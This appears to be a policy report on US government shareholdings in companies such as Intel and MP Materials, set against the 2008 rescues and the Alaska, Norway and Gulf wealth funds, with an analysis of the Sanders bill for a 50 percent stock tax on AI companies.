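The administration has used other kinds of investment and support at other companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which runs the only rare-earth mine in the United States. The stock pays a 7 percent dividend and converts into ordinary shares at $30.03. *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the stock, together with a warrant at the same price, could give the Pentagon about 15 percent of the company. The Pentagon also guaranteed MP Materials $110 a kilogram for ten years, nearly twice the market price, for its main product, the metals used in strong magnets. If the market price were $60, the Pentagon would owe the company $50 on every kilogram, and as a 15 percent owner it would in effect get $7.50 of that back. The price guarantee protects the mine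 if China floods the market, and it probably matters more to the company than the Pentagon's shares do.

The government demanded a golden share in US Steel in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. According to the Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard*, the share carries vetoes over decisions such as closing plants or moving the headquarters, but no conventional economic interest. Trump exercises these powers personally while he is president. Within three months, US Steel had dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the administration objected. The golden share changed a business decision faster than any of the administration's ordinary shares are known to have done.

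In August 2025 the government began requiring Nvidia and AMD to pay 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales in China in return for export licences, Fortune (2025) reported. It later raised the rate to 25 percent for Nvidia's more powerful chips. Neither company gave up any shares. The payments are effectively royalties, although royalties normally pay for something the owner supplied, and the government supplied only permission to export.

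### The whole portfolio

By July 30, 2026, the administration had announced $27.6 billion of investments across 37 deals, according to *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026), a tracker run by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. By late October, the count was 43 and the total about $30 billion, according to *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese report of figures from the Wall Street Journal and the Council. Intel makes up nearly a third of that total. Chips and critical minerals together account for more than 80 percent of the value, the investment bank Jefferies found in *When Washington Takes a Stake*.

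The counts differ because nobody publishes an official one. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had counted 40 stakes by late October. It leaves out deals by the Development Finance Corporation, a federal body that invests mainly abroad, because Congress passed a law in 2018 expressly allowing it to own shares. Some stakes on either list are only letters of intent. On October 22, for example, the Commerce Department signed letters for $389 million in research awards to four private companies, two of them developing nuclear fusion, and asked each for a non-voting stake.

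The government sometimes gains a stake when someone else puts up the money. In October 2026 it announced that Japan would provide up to $21 billion for two factories that the chipmaker GlobalFoundries plans to build in New York. The Commerce Department is to get about 4 percent of the company, on top of the 3 percent it already had. Ehsan valued the combined 7 percent at about $1.8 billion.

At least four agencies hold the stakes. Commerce is responsible for most of them, and there is no combined ledger. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, explained why the results are hard to follow. Federal budget rules treat a purchase of shares as spending and provide very little way to record returns, so no budget document shows the rise in Intel's value. Private companies such as the magnet maker Vulcan Elements file nothing with the securities regulator.

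Each agency also handles any votes that come with its stakes. GAO and the departments' inspectors general can look into particular deals, but Congress has not created a body to oversee the portfolio. The usual conflict-of-interest rules do not bind the president, who can move these companies' share prices with a social media post. Roytburg reported that accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel stock in March 2026. The White House says his children manage the trust that holds his assets, and nobody has alleged insider trading.

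Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, has called the stakes "a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund". Such a fund normally has a single manager, published accounts and a rule for spending the returns, but this portfolio has none of these. The portfolio will probably outlast the administration. Progressive Democrats are already considering how to use the stakes for their own goals after the 2028 election, according to *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026).

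### Is it legal?

The CHIPS Act allows the Commerce Department to support chip factories through grants, loans, loan guarantees and similar agreements. It does not mention shares. A broader clause lets the department enter into "other transactions" on terms it considers appropriate, and exchanging money for shares is arguably one. The counterargument is that Congress authorises share ownership explicitly when it intends to allow it, as it did for the Development Finance Corporation. No court has decided the question. Intel warned investors that Congress, the courts or a later administration could find the deal "unauthorized, void or voidable".

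The government had promised Intel the grant in a contract signed in November 2024, and an agency can't normally add new conditions to a contract on its own after signing it. If the department had refused to pay, Intel could have sued for the money it had earned. Instead Intel agreed to amend the contract, which two parties may always do, so a challenger has to show that the agreement was not voluntary. That is hard to prove, because a company must generally show that it accepted the terms involuntarily, that it had no real alternative and that the government's own wrongful acts put it in that position. Hard bargaining by a powerful customer isn't enough. The notes of Shapiro's call help Paisner show wrongful acts by the government, though Intel's directors could have refused and gone to court.

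The payments by Nvidia and AMD face a more basic obstacle, since the US Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on exports. The Supreme Court has applied the ban strictly, and in 1996 it struck down a federal tax on insurance for goods on their way abroad, even though the tax also applied to other insurance. The law on export controls also forbids the government from charging a fee for a licence application. The administration would have a weak case if it argued that the payments were not a tax because the companies had agreed to them, since the alternative was to lose the sales.

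In January 2026 the administration found a neater way around the ban on export taxes. It imposed a 25 percent import tariff on the chips, which are made in Taiwan and pass through the United States on their way to China. A court might still treat this as an export tax, but someone has to sue first, and the companies with the clearest right to do so need export licences from the administration.

### The rescues of 2008

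The federal government last owned large stakes in major companies after the 2008 financial crisis. It had not planned to, and most of the companies would have gone bankrupt without its help. Those stakes are a useful comparison mainly because they can be traced from purchase to sale.

In September 2008 the Federal Reserve lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG and demanded 79.9 percent of the company in return. The government's total commitment eventually reached $182 billion. Between May 2011 and December 2012 the Treasury sold its shares in six public offerings, at prices from $29 to $32.50. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve made a combined profit of $22.7 billion. This was a respectable return, but a private investor would have expected a much higher one for taking on a collapsing insurer during a financial panic.

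The Treasury did worse with General Motors. It put in $49.5 billion and received 60.8 percent of the company that emerged from bankruptcy in 2009. It sold almost half of its shares at $33 when the company listed in November 2010, sold 200 million back to GM at $27.50 two years later, and sold the rest on the market by December 2013. It recovered about $39 billion, a loss of roughly $10.5 billion. The whole car programme lost about $9 billion, although the think tank CSIS, in *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, wrongly cites the industry's rescue as a case where returns offset the cost to taxpayers. The better defence of the rescue is that it saved a great many jobs during a recession, which was its purpose.

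Congress supervised these stakes far more closely than it supervises today's. When it created the $700 billion rescue fund, known as TARP, it also set up an oversight panel and a special inspector general who reported to Congress every quarter, and it told GAO to audit the fund regularly. Even so, the inspector general complained in 2009 that the public wasn't being told what companies did with the money. The law also required the Treasury to take warrants or other securities from most companies it helped, so there was little doubt about its authority to hold them.

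Officials tried to keep their distance as shareholders, too. Three independent trustees held and voted the AIG shares on the Treasury's behalf. At GM, the Treasury promised to vote only on directors and a few major matters, such as mergers. But a government can exercise control over a company that depends on it for cash without owning any shares. In March 2009, when the government was still only a lender to GM, it forced out the company's chief executive, Rick Wagoner.

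AIG's former chief executive, Maurice Greenberg, ran Starr International, which had been AIG's largest shareholder. In 2011 Starr sued the government for at least $25 billion, arguing that the Federal Reserve had no right to take shares in AIG. In 2015 Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims agreed, holding that the law let the Federal Reserve charge interest on an emergency loan but not demand ownership as well. He awarded Starr nothing, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless. In 2017 an appeals court threw out the ruling that the stake was illegal, holding that the claim belonged to AIG, whose board had decided not to sue, and not to one of its shareholders.

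Wheeler's reasoning would fit the CHIPS Act quite well, since that law also lists forms of support without mentioning ownership, but no one can rely on it as precedent any longer. Paisner has avoided the problem that defeated Starr by suing on Intel's behalf, although he must still persuade the court that the directors cannot be trusted to decide whether to sue. If he does, damages should be easier for him to establish than they were for Starr, because Intel, though struggling in August 2025, was worth more than $100 billion and was not about to collapse.

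### Should taxpayers share the gain this way?

Lutnick defended the Intel deal by saying, "We should get an equity stake for our money." The principle is hard to fault. When a grant makes a company more valuable, its shareholders get the benefit, and the CHIPS Act doesn't require taxpayers to prefer that outcome. There is also a security argument for the deal, since CSIS notes that over 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips come from Taiwan. A company that the government partly owns may find it easier to attract the private money it needs to build factories in the US.

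However, the original grant already gave taxpayers a share of any unusually large gain, through the cash-flow payments that the department gave up, and it paid Intel only as the factories progressed. By removing both conditions, the department exchanged a claim tied to chip production in the United States, which Congress wanted, for one tied to Intel's share price. Only the warrant still ties the deal to the factories. The shares have so far been the better investment by a wide margin, but that does not show whether the deal has increased chip production.

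Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute warned at the time that technology companies might feel pressure to buy inferior Intel chips to please Trump, Fortune (2025) reported. The notes of Shapiro's call make this more plausible, because they suggest that the government offered to use its influence with customers as part of the deal. A customer that chooses Intel to please the government may raise the value of the public's shares while making its own products worse, and the public would see only the rise in share value. Rivals of a state-backed company have a similar complaint when they compete with it for grants or when the government decides which chips may be exported. Utilities and atomic energy illustrate this conflict between the government's roles more fully.

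Intel told its investors that other government bodies might now try to convert their existing grants to the company into shares, or refuse to give it new ones. Any other company with a federal grant could come to expect the same and value the next grant less. A company that expects to pay for a subsidy later, on terms it can't foresee, will also build less in response to it.

A single share price is a poor basis for judging the policy. Trump told an interviewer on July 2, 2026, "I think we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months." The paper gain was only about $52 billion even at Intel's record close of $140.94, ten days earlier. By November 6 the stock had fallen to $56.28 and the gain to about $15.5 billion, according to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026). The chip designers Arm and Marvell had fallen by about as much from their own June records,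 so most of the drop probably reflects little about Intel and nothing about whether the deal was wise.

Phillips points out that the government can hold the shares through such swings because it does not rely on them to pay its bills. But a president who boasts about the share price has a reason to protect it. The government would also find it hard to sell quickly. The agreement allows it to sell only through large public offerings, so it cannot sell the shares gradually on the market, as the Treasury did with the last of its GM stock.

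### Why Intel is a poor model for frontier developers

The administration could get its Intel shares cheaply because the company needed cash and was waiting for $8.87 billion that the government controlled. Frontier developers have no such need for government money. Anthropic raised about $93.5 billion in its November listing, more than ten times what Intel got from the deal. At Anthropic's first-day value, 9.9 percent of the company would cost about $173 billion. The $30 billion the administration has committed to all its stakes would buy less than 2 percent.

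The federal government also has no grant to the AI developers that it could convert into shares, as it did with Intel. Losing their Pentagon contracts would hardly affect the developers, and the larger tax breaks for data centres come mostly from the states.

Washington has nonetheless considered a stake in OpenAI, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* discusses. To bargain for one, it would have to offer something other than cash, and Nvidia would be the closer parallel. Nvidia, then the world's most valuable company, agreed to hand over part of its Chinese revenue because it needed a licence. AI developers may also need permission to sell abroad. A stake obtained in exchange for that permission would cost the Treasury nothing, but it would be open to the same objection as the plan to trade shares for energy permits and security clearances.

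## The Alaska, Norwegian and Gulf wealth funds

A sovereign wealth fund invests for the public on a state's behalf, and the Trump administration's shareholdings fall well short of one. Advocates of a public stake in AI often cite oil-funded examples. The Sanders bill in the U.S. Senate, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), lists Alaska's oil dividends among its findings and would allow a yearly payout of 5 percent, much like Alaska's. Norway's fund is about 25 times as large as Alaska's but makes no direct payments to individuals. Several Gulf funds already own shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

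### Alaska's dividend

In 1968 oil companies announced a huge find at Prudhoe Bay, on land owned by the state of Alaska. The state auctioned drilling leases for $900 million the next year and soon spent the money. In 1976 voters amended the state constitution to put at least 25 percent of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund, whose principal the legislature cannot spend.

The Alaska Permanent Fund held $91.9 billion at the end of June 2026, according to the state agency that manages it, the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (APFC, 2026). Oil now adds very little to the fund, which earned $10.1 billion on its investments in the year to June and received $535 million in royalties. APFC aims to keep 34 percent of the money in listed shares and the rest in bonds, private companies, property and other assets. The governor appoints all six of the agency's trustees, who oversee the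 fund's investments and shareholder votes.

Alaska has paid its residents a dividend since 1982. The first plan would have given each adult $50 for every year of residence since statehood in 1959, but the US Supreme Court struck it down, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*. Every eligible resident, children included, now gets the same amount. For more than three decades, a formula in state law set the total payout at roughly a tenth of the fund's realised income over five years.

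The formula stopped determining the dividend in 2016. Oil revenue had collapsed, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed nearly half of the money for that year's dividend. A state senator and two former legislators sued, but the Alaska Supreme Court (2017) upheld the veto. The dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs", the judges wrote, in a passage that iNFOnews quoted. The formula is still law, but the legislature sets the dividend in the yearly budget and doesn't have to follow it.

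Since 2018 Alaska has taken about 5 percent of the Permanent Fund's average value each year. The legislature splits this draw between the dividend and public services.

| Year | Payment per resident | Total paid | Draw on the fund that fiscal year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3,284 | $2.1 billion | $3.4 billion |
| 2023 | $1,312 | $0.8 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $1.1 billion | $3.7 billion |
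| 2025 | $1,000 | about $0.6 billion | $3.8 billion |
| 2026 | $1,200 | about $0.7 billion | $4.0 billion |

The payments include energy relief in 2022, 2024 and 2026, not all of which came from the draw. The totals up to 2024 are from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*.

Alaska's annual payment to residents fell by 70 percent between 2022 and 2025, although the state's draw from its Permanent Fund rose every year. The fund had just lost money when Alaskans got their record payment in 2022, but oil prices had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine, increasing the state's other revenue. The state Senate approved $5,500 a person, the House refused, as the Peninsula Clarion reported, and the two settled on a $2,622 dividend plus $662 for energy costs. Governor Mike Dunleavy said afterwards that the figure was "a political decision" and that no formula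 had produced it.

In 2025 Alaska's governor, Mike Dunleavy, proposed a dividend of about $3,900 per person. Oil revenue was falling, and the legislature chose $1,000, the smallest in the state's history after inflation (Stone, 2025, *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*). A family of four received $9,136 less than it had three years earlier.

Residents absorb these swings because the state now depends on the fund. Alaska has no income tax or statewide sales tax, and the fund supplies more than 66 percent of the state's annual revenue, according to APFC's *Mid Fiscal Year Review*. The same draw funds schools, police and the dividend, so spending more on one leaves less for the others. The 2026 dividend was $1,000 before energy relief and went to just under 600,000 people, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026), so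 it used about 15 percent of the draw.

Alaska's constitution protects only part of the state's Permanent Fund. The principal, about $73.8 billion in June 2026, cannot be spent. The other $18.1 billion is in an earnings reserve that the legislature can spend by a simple majority. The legislature can also let inflation erode the principal, and in the last fiscal year it skipped an estimated $1.5 billion transfer meant to prevent this. The trustees want a constitutional amendment that would merge the two parts and secure the inflation protection. The amendment would still leave the size of the dividend to the legislature.

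### What the dividend does to work and poverty

A common worry about paying everyone a dividend is that people will work less. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that closely resembled it before 1982. The share of Alaskans with jobs was about what the comparison predicted, while the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people do work less, but that residents spend their dividends locally, which creates jobs for others.

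In *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes* (2023), Andrew Bibler, Mouhcine Guettabi and Matthew Reimer used year-to-year changes in the dividend's size to estimate that an extra $1,000 a person shrinks the labour market by about 0.8 percent over a year. An effect that small would be hard to detect in a comparison between states, so both studies may well be right.

The dividend reduces poverty. In a 2018 study of Alaska's Indigenous peoples, the economist Matthew Berman estimated that it had cut the poverty rate among those in rural areas from 28 to 22 percent. Reducing an equal payment also hurts the poor most, since $1,000 is 5 percent of a $20,000 income but 0.5 percent of a $200,000 one. *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* (Keithley, 2026) adds that most families elsewhere have little investment income. In 2024 the middle fifth of American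 households averaged about $1,300 in interest, dividends, rent and similar income, compared with $10,200 for the top fifth.

None of this shows what would happen if a dividend were large enough to live on, because hardly anyone can quit a job on $1,000 or even $3,000 a year.

### Norway's many small stakes

Norway takes most of the profit from its oil. It taxes oil companies' profits at 78 percent, owns shares of many fields directly and holds about two-thirds of Equinor, the largest producer. The government puts the oil money it doesn't need for its budget into the Government Pension Fund Global. The fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner (more than $2.3 trillion) at the end of September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is over $390,000 for each citizen, as Zuckerman (2026) calculated in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*

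Most of the Norwegian fund's value comes from investment returns. By June, the government had put in about 5,600 billion kroner, net of withdrawals, and the investments had earned another 15,210 billion, according to *The investments*, a report by NBIM, the arm of Norway's central bank that manages the fund.

Under a guideline from 2001, Norway's government may spend only the fund's expected return after inflation, which it now puts at 3 percent a year, though it can spend more in a recession and should spend less in a boom. At the September value, 3 percent is about 660 billion kroner, or roughly $12,500 for each Norwegian, and it pays for ordinary public services. The fund has earned 4.5 percent a year after inflation and costs since 1998, so at that pace it would keep growing. Alaska's 5 percent is harder to sustain, because the investments there must earn 5 percent plus inflation to keep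 their value after inflation. The Juneau Empire's *Alaska Permanent Fund improves after money-losing year but withdrawals still exceed earnings* reported that they fell short of this over the five fiscal years to 2023.

Norway's spending guideline is a political agreement that parliament could drop at any time, but several other arrangements make the money harder to misuse. The finance ministry sets the overall strategy and the central bank picks the investments. The fund buys nothing in Norway, so ministers cannot use it to rescue local companies. It may not hold more than 10 percent of the votes in any company, and on average it owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed companies, according to 中财网's *全球最大主权财富基金三季度亏损近300亿美元，继续对大型科技股保持谨慎* (2026).

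Norway's central bank votes the fund's shares, and did so at 6,899 shareholder meetings in the first half of 2026. It publishes how it will vote five days before each meeting, so anyone can check whether it has followed its own principles. But a stake of 1 or 2 percent rarely decides a vote, and Alphabet's founders can outvote all its other shareholders combined.

Norway also publishes a list of companies excluded from the fund. A Council on Ethics used to recommend exclusions, such as companies that make nuclear weapons, and the central bank decided whether to adopt them. In November 2025 parliament suspended the council's recommendations after the finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the biggest American technology companies because of their work for Israel. Technology makes up 32.2 percent of the fund's shares, or about 23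 percent of the whole fund, so a sale would have been very expensive.

In October 2026, a government committee proposed letting the fund own some makers of nuclear weapons and giving the central bank more responsibility for following up with companies, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026), from Norway's News in English, reports that politicians in the parties the government depends on were furious. Norway suspended the fund's ethical rules when it had to choose between them and its large investments in a few companies. Any public owner with strict ethical rules and similar investments will eventually face the same choice.

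### The Gulf funds and their shares in AI developers

The Gulf states also invest their oil and gas income, but ruling families decide how to use it. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and the Kuwait Investment Authority each have around $1 trillion, by outside estimates, and mostly spread it across many investments, as Norway does. Others focus on large direct investments. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, which had more than $900 billion at the end of 2024, has spent heavily on building new cities at home. The Qatar Investment Authority has over $500 billion.

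MGX is the fund most involved in AI. Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's older state funds, set it up in 2024 with G42, a local technology company. MGX has not published its current size or any rule for paying money out, though early reports said it might manage more than $100 billion. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and the president's brother. Because a politician runs it, MGX has no protection from political control, so it can commit billions quickly and Abu Dhabi can use it for foreign policy.

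Company announcements and court filings disclose the main known holdings of foreign state funds in the three developers. Some of the investors may have sold their stakes since then.

| Developer | State investor | Disclosed investment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | MGX | Part of several funding rounds since October 2024, amounts undisclosed |
| Anthropic | Mubadala | About $500 million of shares from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX, 2024 |
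| Anthropic | GIC (Singapore) | Co-led a $30 billion round in February 2026, own amount undisclosed |
| Anthropic | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority, Temasek (Singapore) | Parts of the same round, amounts undisclosed |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | Humain, which belongs to the Saudi fund | $3 billion in early 2026, later exchanged for SpaceX shares |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | MGX, Qatar Investment Authority, Oman Investment Authority | Parts of several rounds, amounts undisclosed |

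Mubadala bought its shares when Anthropic was worth less than $20 billion, about a hundredth of its value after the November listing. If Mubadala kept them, it has made a very large gain, even after dilution.

No developer has announced a board seat or a veto for any of these funds. One reason is that a foreign investor seeking a board seat at a company with sensitive technology, or access to its unpublished technical information, can face a US national security review. A small passive stake usually does not trigger one. But investors can have influence without votes, because a company that expects to raise money again has a reason to keep them happy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in a July 2025 memo obtained by WIRED that Gulf money would probably enrich dictators and might give them some leverage. He still wanted it because staying at the frontier takes so much capital.

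Norway's fund, by contrast, owns shares in Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and other listed companies that earn money from AI, because they are in the index it follows. It should also acquire shares in SpaceX and Anthropic as the index adds them. These governments' holdings show that a state can own part of a frontier developer without much trouble, but because they all paid for their shares, the holdings don't support the argument that a state should get its part for free.

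### How far AI resembles oil

That argument depends on the public having a claim to AI similar to Alaska's claim to its oil. The Sanders bill makes that claim by calling AI "a public resource", but the comparison has two weaknesses.

The oil behind the Alaska and Norwegian funds was public property before anyone drilled for it. Alaska owned the land at Prudhoe Bay, and Norway declared in 1963 that the seabed off its coast belonged to the state. Companies bid for permission to extract the oil, and they knew the terms. AI companies, by contrast, built their models themselves. They drew on public research and writing, but neither gives the state title to the models.

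Oil deposits also can't be moved, so if a company leaves Norway to avoid its 78 percent tax, another will come to extract the oil. An AI developer, by contrast, could copy a finished model to another country within hours and hire its next researchers there. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast between oil, which comes from particular places, and AI, which companies present as something that any country can "grow".

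Still, these companies are only partly mobile. They can't move their existing data centres, and the US government controls where the most advanced chips can be sent. Their American customers would also stay behind, and Congress can tax what a foreign company earns from them. A developer would probably accept a fairly heavy tax before giving up the American market, but a much lighter one might lead it to build its next data centre elsewhere.

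Defenders of the comparison have a good reply that doesn't depend on who owned what. Oil makes governments rich because it sells for far more than it costs to pump. Economists call this excess a rent, meaning income beyond what was needed to get the work done. Rents come from scarcity, and a few AI developers may be collecting them too, because very few companies can get enough chips, electricity and specialist staff to build a frontier model. Customers who have organised their work around one model may also find it costly to switch. Investors clearly expect rents of some kind, since they value these companies at far more than the companies have spent.

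A government can take part of a project's returns without driving the business away if it takes only rent, the amount above what investors need to make the project worth funding. Suppose a developer spends $100 billion on a new model, and its investors would have accepted $115 billion back. If the model brings in $180 billion, the extra $65 billion is rent, and the state could tax away most of it while leaving the project worth funding. If the state instead owned half of the company without having paid for it, it would take $90 billion. The investors would then get back less than they had put in, and they would not fund the next model.

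Norway solved this problem by sharing the costs. Since 2022 oil companies have been able to deduct their investments immediately when calculating the special tax that makes up most of the 78 percent, and the state refunds that tax's share of any losses. This is very close to the silent partnership that E. Cary Brown described in 1948. The scarcity argument therefore supports a tax on exceptional profits much better than it supports free shares.

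The developers also might not earn large rents at all. Zuckerman notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have struggled to turn a profit and may be looking for protection from Chinese competition. If competition drives down the price of AI, the rents could go to chipmakers, or to nobody, and customers would benefit from lower prices. The government can tax exceptional profits after it sees who earns them, but if it takes shares in three or four developers, it has to guess in advance.

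The timing of a public claim also matters, because a share price already includes the rents that investors expect. Someone who bought Anthropic stock at $97.17 has paid the earlier owners for those rents, so a free public stake would take them from the wrong person. Alaska mostly avoided this by claiming its royalties in the leases, before the companies found out how much oil there was.

### AI shares or the whole market?

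Alaska and Norway collect money from one industry and invest it in others. Norway went further in 2019, when it decided to sell the fund's shares in companies that only explore for and produce oil. The country already loses a lot of money when oil prices fall, and it did not want its savings to fall at the same time. Following the Norwegian design would mean taxing AI profits and investing the money across the whole economy.

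The normal advice is to diversify. If a fund owns only AI developers, a single event could hurt all of them at once, and investors don't earn a higher return for risks they could have avoided by diversifying. Trond Grande, the deputy head of Norway's fund, said in October that an AI accident or a backlash against the technology would hit share prices, and that the fund holds slightly less than the index in some big technology companies. A broad fund also already owns a lot of AI, since seven large American technology companies, all with big investments in AI, make up about a third of the S&P 500, according to Zuckerman.

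The case for a concentrated fund is that it could insure people against job loss, which some advocates want from a public stake. An asset that rises when wages fall is worth more to people who live on wages than its average return suggests, just as people buy fire insurance knowing they will probably lose money on it.

Whether AI shares would work as insurance against job losses depends on who profits when those losses occur. The table compares two funds that each start with $1 trillion and pay out 5 percent a year, split among 340 million people. The changes in value are hypothetical.

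| What happens | Fund of AI developers | Yearly payment | Whole-market fund | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces many workers and the developers keep the profits | $3.0 trillion | $441 | $1.5 trillion | $221 |
| AI replaces many workers but competition keeps AI cheap | $0.5 trillion | $74 | $1.4 trillion | $206 |
| AI disappoints and wages hold up | $0.3 trillion | $44 | $0.8 trillion | $118 |

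The AI fund does much better in the first row. In the second row, people lose just as many jobs, but the gains go to the companies that use cheap AI, which only the broad fund owns. Since nobody knows which outcome is more likely, the broad fund looks like the safer insurance. A government that strongly expected the first outcome could add some extra AI shares to it.

Both funds would face the same political problem as Alaska's, whose legislature cut the dividend when oil revenue fell. The federal government gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages, so widespread job losses would reduce that revenue just as people most needed the dividend, and Congress would be under similar pressure to cut it. Norway saves surplus revenue, but the United States runs a deficit, and economists quoted by Zuckerman warn that it would have to borrow to buy its shares. A tax paid in stock avoids the borrowing,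 but the government could still sell that stock to reduce its debt, so keeping it is a bet that the shares will earn more than the interest on that debt.

The payments in the table are also very small. Alaska can pay a noticeable dividend because its fund holds about $124,000 for each resident. The United States would need about $42 trillion to match that. At a 5 percent payout, a $1,000 dividend for every American would require a $6.8 trillion fund. The latest values of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, including SpaceX's rocket business, add up to about $4.95 trillion. If the public owned all of these three companies, the same payout would be about $730 a person. If the companies became ten times as valuable, it would be $7,300, which would matter a great deal to a household that had lost its wages.

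## The Sanders bill for a 50 percent tax paid in stock

Alaska and Norway built their funds on oil that the state already owned, but Senator Bernie Sanders would build one on shares of companies that the government doesn't own. On June 1, 2026, he told the Senate that he wanted to tax the largest AI companies' stock, which he called "far more valuable" than their profits, Thomson Reuters reported. On June 18 he introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would make those companies give half of their shares to a new federal fund. Seven commissioners would vote the shares, and Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year.

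### Which companies would owe the tax

A company would owe the tax once its gross receipts from AI business passed $200 million in a year, counting its affiliates' receipts along with its own. The U.S. Senate bill recognises four kinds of AI business:

- Developing, distributing or selling a model that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, about half of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. The Treasury would adjust the figure each year as training methods improve.
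- Running data centres that develop or operate AI models at scale, or that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have liquid cooling or very high power to each rack.
- Making chips, computers, networking equipment or storage for AI data centres or large-scale AI work.
- Researching or making robots that use AI to do commercial or industrial work with some independence from people.

This list covers many companies besides the frontier developers. Nvidia would owe half of its stock, and data centre landlords such as Equinix and Digital Realty probably would too. On paper, the definition also covers foreign companies such as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced AI chips, although the Treasury would struggle to collect shares in Taiwan.

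Many of these companies also have other businesses, so the Federal Trade Commission would make each of them separate its AI business from the rest within 90 days. The tax would fall only on the AI part. Alphabet would have to split off Google's models and data centres, and SpaceX would have to split off xAI. AT&T took two years to break itself up in the 1980s after agreeing to do so, and its local telephone companies were much easier to tell apart than Google's search engine and AI, which run on the same servers.

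The separated company could not run, invest in or lend to any other kind of business, and no company in another kind of business could hold it. Amazon and Microsoft would therefore have to give up their stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI. Read literally, the same clause would also stop index funds from owning the stock, because their business is investing. Sanders presumably doesn't intend that, but the bill never defines "hold".

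### A free share for every share sold

The company would have to pay in newly issued shares, even if its charter limits how many it may issue. Suppose it has 100 shares and is worth $1,000. To give the fund half, it must issue another 100, and each share falls from $10 to $5. If it later sells 10 shares to investors, it owes the fund 10 more.

| | Private shares | Fund's shares | Fund's percentage |
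|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tax | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| After the tax | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| After selling 10 shares to investors | 110 | 100 | 47.6 |
| After issuing 10 matching shares | 110 | 110 | 50 |

The matching shares protect the public from dilution at the original owners' expense. Investors know that the company must give the fund a share for each one they buy, so they will pay only about $4.76 a share, and the company raises $47.62. It is now worth $1,047.62 and has 220 shares. The fund's holding has risen from $500 to $523.81, although the fund put in nothing. The original owners' holding has fallen by the same $23.81, which is half of the money raised.

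The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders calls the tax "one-time" in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, but the matching rule makes it a recurring 50 percent tax on raising money by selling stock. The original owners break even only if the company turns each new dollar into two dollars of value. On the $11 billion OpenAI raised in early November, the free shares would have cost its existing owners about $5.5 billion.

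A company can avoid this by borrowing or by spending its own profits, since neither creates new shares. Alphabet could do that easily. A young developer with no profits mostly can't, and neither can real estate trusts like Equinix, which must pay out most of their income and so regularly sell new stock to grow.

The matching rule also covers shares that employees receive as pay, even if the company promised them before the law passed. AI companies pay their staff heavily in stock, and each share paid to an employee would dilute the other private owners twice. The companies would probably switch to cash, which start-ups have less of.

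The penalty for underpaying is confusingly drafted. It recalculates the tax at 60 percent, so a company with 100 shares would have to issue 150 new ones. The aim is presumably to leave the fund with 60 percent of a company that refuses to pay. Read literally, though, the clause adds those 150 shares to the 100 already owed, which would give the fund 71 percent.

### What half of the votes can do

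Sanders said the voting shares would let Americans "prevent AI developments which will negatively impact their lives", according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. If the fund holds 100 of a company's 200 shares, a proposal needs 101 votes to pass when everyone takes part. The fund can therefore defeat any proposal, but it can't pass its own if all the private owners vote against it.

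But not everyone votes. If the owners of only 70 private shares vote, the fund has 100 of the 170 votes and wins. Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, normally requires a majority of all shares for a merger or a charter change, so the fund would still need at least one private share on its side for those. But board elections usually go to the candidates with the most votes, so at a listed company with ordinary turnout, the fund could elect the whole board. The bill requires the commission to seat as many directors as its votes allow, so the power to block could easily turn into full control.

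If all the private owners vote, as founders with large blocks usually do, the fund and the owners could deadlock, and the Sanders bill has no tiebreaker. Germany has long had a similar arrangement in its largest companies, where employees choose half of the supervisory board. German law breaks ties by giving a second vote to the chair, whom the shareholders can in effect pick.

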